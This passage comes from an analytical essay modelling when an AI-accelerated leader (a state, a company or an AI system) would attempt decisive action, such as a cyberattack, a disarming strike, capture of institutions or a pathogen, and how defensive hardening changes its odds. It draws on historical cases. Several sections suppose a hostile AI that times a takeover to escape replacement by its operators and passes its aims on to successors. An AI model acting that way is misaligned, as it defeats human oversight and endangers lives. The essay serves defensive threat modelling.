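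Shortages of computing power could have the same effect. Many new algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, capability equals computing power multiplied by either computing power or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. A company with 10 units of computing power would then double its capability by raising its efficiency from 5 to 10, but gain nothing by raising it from 10 to 1,000. To use any further gains its AI had discovered, it would need more chips. Getting them takes time, and rival governments might notice.

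Acceleration may also be narrow. AI improves fastest at tasks where it can quickly check its own answers, such as programming and mathematics, so Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in these is more likely in the near term than one across all tasks. An AI that looks for software flaws can often confirm one by making the program crash, but there is no comparable test for whether it has found every hidden missile launcher. Of the four routes to decisive action, a leader's margin might therefore grow first, and most, in cyberattack, where it also has the least to build.

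A leader that stops selling its best models to protect its secrets gives up revenue it could have spent on chips. If the acceleration depends on ever more computing power, Kokotajlo's quiet company may fall behind a rival that keeps its customers. If the acceleration depends mostly on software, staying quiet is much less of a disadvantage.

### How long anyone has stayed ahead

The formula's other input is the leader's lead in time, which has so far been short for individual models. Epoch AI measured how long each top-scoring model stayed at the head of its index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for as long as 100 days. At five times the present speed, a seven-week lead gives a ratio of about 4 in the formula, well short of 10.

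These figures are for individual models, but a late leader is a company or a state. GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days to OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro. Before that, OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor, o1, for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row. A lead of that length would be worth about 250 at five times the speed, far above 40. Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes of leading company since March 2023, so companies have stayed in first place for about three to four months on average, close to the four months in the example.

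OpenAI's 194 days in first place coincided with a small acceleration. o1-mini and o1 were among the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began rising almost twice as fast at roughly the time these methods spread. The progress did not stay in one company, and OpenAI lost first place to Google. Since September 2024 the best score has risen steadily, without accelerating again. This is only one case, and it is a mild test of what a late acceleration would do, because the speed-up was less than twofold and people still did most of the research.

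Epoch AI also counts any model with a higher score as the new leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, so some leads may have lasted longer than its index shows. The index can include only models that somebody has tested, which is a more serious limit for judging a late leader. Google DeepMind's unreleased mathematics system, for example, appears in Epoch AI's list without a score. If a company stopped releasing its best models when its research began to accelerate, the index would show its last public model being overtaken while the company was pulling further ahead.

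## When hardening stops a leader and when it only raises the price

A leader far enough ahead to act still has to decide whether it should. A simple inequality relates its odds of success to what it could win or lose, and hardening can change the odds or the stakes.

### The leader's decision

Let p be the chance that decisive action succeeds. V is what the leader gains by succeeding, F is what it loses by failing, and K is the cost of trying, which it pays either way. All three amounts are relative to what would happen if the leader did nothing, and they cover everything it cares about, including lives and reputation. On average, acting brings

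p × V − (1 − p) × F − K

Acting pays if this is above zero, which is the same as

p > (F + K) / (V + F)

A government might value success at 100 and lose 300 by failing, perhaps because its rival would reply with nuclear weapons. If it also loses 20 by trying, whether or not it succeeds, it needs at least an 80% chance of success to justify the attempt. An AI system that expects its operators to shut it down soon has much less to lose, so its loss from failing (F) might be only 20.

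| Leader | V | F | K | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 100 | 300 | 20 | 80% |
| Government, after hardening raises the cost | 100 | 300 | 60 | 90% |
| Leader with little to lose | 100 | 20 | 20 | 33% |
| Leader with little to lose, after the same rise | 100 | 20 | 60 | 67% |

The extra cost raises the bar for the desperate leader by 33 percentage points but for the government by only ten, because the government's decision already depends mostly on its fear of failure. Threats of punishment have more effect on the government. They can deter a government for decades, but they hardly affect a leader that expects to lose nearly everything anyway.

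Punishment also can't deter every leader. Raising the government's F from 300 to 3,000 would raise the chance of success it needs before acting from 80% to about 97%, but a leader that was certain of success would still act. To stop every leader, defenders would have to bring p close to zero or make the attempt cost more than success is worth. The second is hard against a leader that wants the whole world.

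Some forms of hardening mainly lower p, such as repaired software, air filters, missile decoys and command systems that keep working when the leader attacks them. Saturation would bring p to zero for a cyberattack, which would stop even a leader with nothing to lose.

Retaliation raises F, as does anything that helps victims identify the attacker or keeps courts independent enough to imprison people who try to seize power and fail. K rises when the leader has to wait longer, use more computing power or let more people into the secret. Some measures do several of these things at once. Extra missile launchers, for example, make a perfect first strike less likely and a failed one more disastrous.

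The p in the inequality is the leader's own estimate of its chance of success, so a defence it doesn't know about can't deter it. If a country secretly built 20 extra launchers, the real chance of a successful strike would fall, but the leader might attack anyway and fail, with terrible results for both sides. But revealing the whole defence would help the leader plan around it. Decoys partly avoid this problem, since a country can announce that it has hundreds without saying where they are.

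### The easiest route

Suppose the leader's four routes differ only in their chance of success. Defenders can either harden three of them or put all their effort into software.

| Route | No hardening | All but software hardened | Only software hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| Disarming strike | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Capture of institutions | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Pathogen | 40% | 10% | 40% |
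| Leader's best route | 85% | 85% | 60% |

The government that needs 80% would launch a cyberattack in the first two cases and hold back in the third. Hardening three routes out of four would have changed nothing, because a leader can choose the least defended route. A leader that needs only 33% would act in all three cases. To stop it, defenders would have to harden software, institutions and public health.

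In practice the routes also differ in F and K, so the most attractive one may not have the best odds. A failed cyberattack on a nuclear power could start a war, whereas a failed attempt to win over officials might look like ordinary lobbying. With V at 100 and K at 20, a cyberattack with an 85% chance of success and an F of 300 brings 20 on average. An attempt to capture institutions with a 60% chance of success and an F of 20 brings 32, so the leader would choose the second route.

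The weakest-route rule can also understate the danger, because a leader may try more than once. If each of three routes has a 30% chance of working and failures go unnoticed, the chance that at least one works is about 66%. Detecting the first attempt would therefore also protect the other routes, if defenders can respond before the next attempt.

How long the action has to work also matters. A leader that wants to govern other countries has to keep control of them for years, against officials who refuse orders and armed forces that survived the first day. A leader that just wants to stay ahead in AI may need only a short disruption. If it erased its rivals' models and delayed them by three months while its own research ran at five times the present speed, the ratio formula from the last section implies its advantage would grow about 13-fold.

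Good backups would help most against this. If the rivals could restore everything within a week, the leader's advantage would grow by only about a fifth. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, the political scientists Bas and Coe (2012) note that a limited attack would presumably destroy less than a full war, but that the attacker might need to repeat it. A late leader might need to attack only once if its rivals could no longer hurt it by the time they recovered.

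### Governments, companies and AI systems

Starting a war would harm an elected government even if it won. In its 1950 policy paper *NSC 68*, the US National Security Council considered a deliberate war against the Soviet Union. It thought a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans", that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive", and that people in Western Europe would be even more likely than Americans to doubt that the war was just. After winning, the United States would have had to build a stable international order with countries that felt this way.

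But a government's position can change. According to the same paper, if the United States withdrew from Europe and Asia and the Soviet Union came to dominate both, many Americans might at some point come to favour a surprise attack in desperation. They would expect such a bad future without an attack that they would have much less to lose from a failed one, which moves the government towards the bottom of the first table. In a late acceleration, a government that believed a rival was about to overtake it for good might reason in the same way.

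Unlike a government, a company that disabled every foreign competitor would still be subject to the police and courts of its own country, which could arrest its executives and take over its data centres. It would need its government's approval, or it would have to capture the government as well. Any of its employees might also inform the authorities, though this protection weakens as AI takes over the engineers' work, because fewer people need to know about the plan.

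An AI system acting for itself might give human deaths no weight, which would leave the pathogen route open to it. Like the AI in Alexander's example, it might also wait until its odds improved. Suppose an AI with V at 100, F at 20 and K at 20 has a 60% chance of success now, but expects 90% in a year because its operators will have come to rely on it. The expected value of acting would be 32 now and 68 in a year. It would do better to wait unless it thought its operators had more than a 53% chance of replacing it first.

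Developers usually replace their models within months, which limits how long an AI can wait but also gives it a reason to act at poor odds. An AI that could pass its aims on to its successors could wait for better odds, so defenders would have to plan for its best chance over many years rather than its chance on an average day.

### Acting before the defences improve

Leaders also consider how their odds will change. If a government has an 85% chance of success this year and expects new defences to cut it to 70% next year, acting now brings 20 on average and acting later brings −40, so it has to choose between acting now and never acting. If it expected the odds to stay at 85%, it could spend a few years negotiating and finding out whether its rival was dangerous.

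Scholars of war call this a closing window. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe a declining state as reasoning that war now is better than war later, and that a later war is likely anyway. One of their examples is Germany's fear of Russia in 1914. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, argues that when attacking is easy, these windows are larger and the danger of preventive war is greater. Finished defences should therefore make war less likely, but the danger comes while they are still being built.

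In Bas and Coe's model, two states bargain repeatedly, and either can start a war that harms both and has an uncertain outcome. In each round, a new weapon has some chance of spreading to one or both states. War is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, likely and lasting. Because the states act on what they expect, one may attack to prevent a change that would never have happened, or stay at peace until a change takes it by surprise. In the late-leader case, the leader fears that its rivals will catch up or complete their defences.

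Using a different model, Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, found that secrecy makes this worse. When both sides can see every military investment, peace holds because the threat of preventive war deters a state from building up. When a state can hide its build-up, its opponent may attack without conclusive proof that one is under way. So openly strengthening a nuclear force might bring a threat from the leader, and doing it secretly might bring an attack. Repairing hospital software or installing air filters is much less likely to provoke either, since neither could be used against the leader.

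Defenders can avoid most of the problem by starting early. If they finish hardening before anyone has a good chance of success, no leader ever has to choose between acting now and never. If they start only after the acceleration is visible, and hardening takes a year to install, the leader faces a deadline. But it would face one anyway, because its lead ends when its rivals accelerate too, and those rivals may be thinking about striking first. If the lead would last only a few months, hardening probably adds little urgency.

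A leader could also be tempted to act before the late acceleration. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* quotes Drexler as calling it extremely implausible that people would face high-level AI without first having AI that an ingenious, well-funded group could use decisively. If so, a company or state that was ahead in the middle of the gradual phase might act then, before the defences were ready, instead of waiting for a stronger system.

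Hardening may also make the action more violent if it happens. A government that could have disabled its rival's data centres by hacking might consider missiles once the software was secure. More launchers and better hiding places would make it fire more weapons. If one warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a launcher, two have a 96% chance and three have 99.2%, assuming they succeed or fail independently. An attacker that wanted to be nearly certain would fire three warheads at each launcher instead of one, and many more people would die.

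A government that cares about those deaths would count them in K and F and so hold back more often, while an AI indifferent to them would not. Good software security combined with poor public health might therefore deter governments but steer a hostile AI towards a pathogen.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States knew throughout its four-year atomic monopoly that the Soviet Union was trying to build a bomb. Bas and Coe report that President Harry Truman wrote himself a note in June 1946 about stocking up on bombs, dropping one on Stalin and eventually setting up a free world. He never acted on it, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

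Others in Washington took the idea seriously. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how a board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini wrote in December 1947 that the United States must be ready to strike before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked these paragraphs for the president's attention. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, publicly recommended preventive war and lost his post for it. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace.

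The odds of a successful American atomic attack were much worse than the word "monopoly" suggests. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a history of the period, puts the American stockpile at 9 warheads in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until the middle of 1948, only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and a crew of 39 needed almost two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year and ordered a practice attack, no crew hit its target. Half the simulated bombs would have landed more than three kilometres away.

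Even perfect delivery might not have been enough to defeat the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a committee of officers reported to the Joint Chiefs on a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. The committee assumed in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) that every planned bomb would reach its target. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. It concluded that the attack would not make the Soviet government surrender, would make most of its people more willing to fight, and would leave Soviet armies able to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East.

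Those armies made an American attack so dangerous. The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, while in March 1949 the Western powers could muster about ten to stop an attack in Europe. American planners expected the Soviets to overrun continental Europe within about six months. In the inequality, Soviet ground forces lowered p and raised F, although the Soviet Union had built them to fight Germany before anyone had an atomic bomb. This is good evidence that a rival can use older technology to hold back a leader if it can seize or destroy something the leader cares about.

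The United States also benefited from its lead without acting on it. During the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949, Soviet forces cut off land access to the western half of the city but left the air routes open, and eventually lifted the blockade. According to the history, this caution came partly from fear of an American nuclear attack. A leader that already gets some of what it wants by being ahead has less to gain from decisive action, so V is smaller.

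Truman's case can't show which of these considerations mattered most, because he had poor odds, a dangerous opponent and moral objections all at once. Bas and Coe think he hesitated partly because he expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb. If so, he misjudged how long his window would stay open. A late leader that measured its lead in months would be less likely to make that mistake.

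Another important difference is that the United States was short of bombs early in its nuclear monopoly. Its stockpile grew 13-fold between 1947 and 1949, just as the monopoly was ending. A company can copy a finished AI model onto every suitable chip it owns within hours, so a late leader could use its early advantage much sooner.

### Iraq's air defences in 1991

Before the war over Kuwait, Iraq's air defences around Baghdad were denser than those of most Eastern European cities during the Cold War, according to an American government report quoted by Balloons to Drones, a site on the history of air power. The network was computer-controlled, had several layers and combined Soviet and French equipment. Yet *Operation Desert Storm* (Kopp, 1993) reports that it collapsed under the first attack by the American-led coalition.

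One explanation is that Iraq had prepared for an older kind of opponent. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, describes Iraq's outdated weapons, sensors and communications facing newer aircraft with precision-guided bombs. The coalition also jammed Iraqi radars and attacked them with missiles that home in on their signals. If AI defences aged the same way, ten years of hardening could fail quickly against a leader several generations ahead.

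But Iraq's air defences were also weak on two sides. Balloons to Drones' *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM* explains that the network was suited to attacks from Iran in the east or Israel in the west, not to a serious threat from the north or south. It was also not designed for a massive assault, and the coalition had many more aircraft than Iran or Israel would have sent. About 8,000 anti-aircraft guns reportedly operated independently of the network, and Iraqi crews were badly trained. Even an attacker with equally old equipment might have found a way through, so the collapse is evidence for the weakest-route rule as well as for the advantage of newer technology.

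Iraq also could not threaten the coalition's home countries with anything like nuclear retaliation. Its air defences could lower p and make the attack more expensive, but they did little to raise F. The Soviet Union of 1948 could have made the United States regret an attack, even though it too could not reliably have kept out every American bomber.

Iraq tried to adapt by reorganising its air force in the five months between the invasion of Kuwait and the first raids of January 1991. That was enough time to move units and write new plans, but not to replace equipment that Iraq had bought over many years for a different war.
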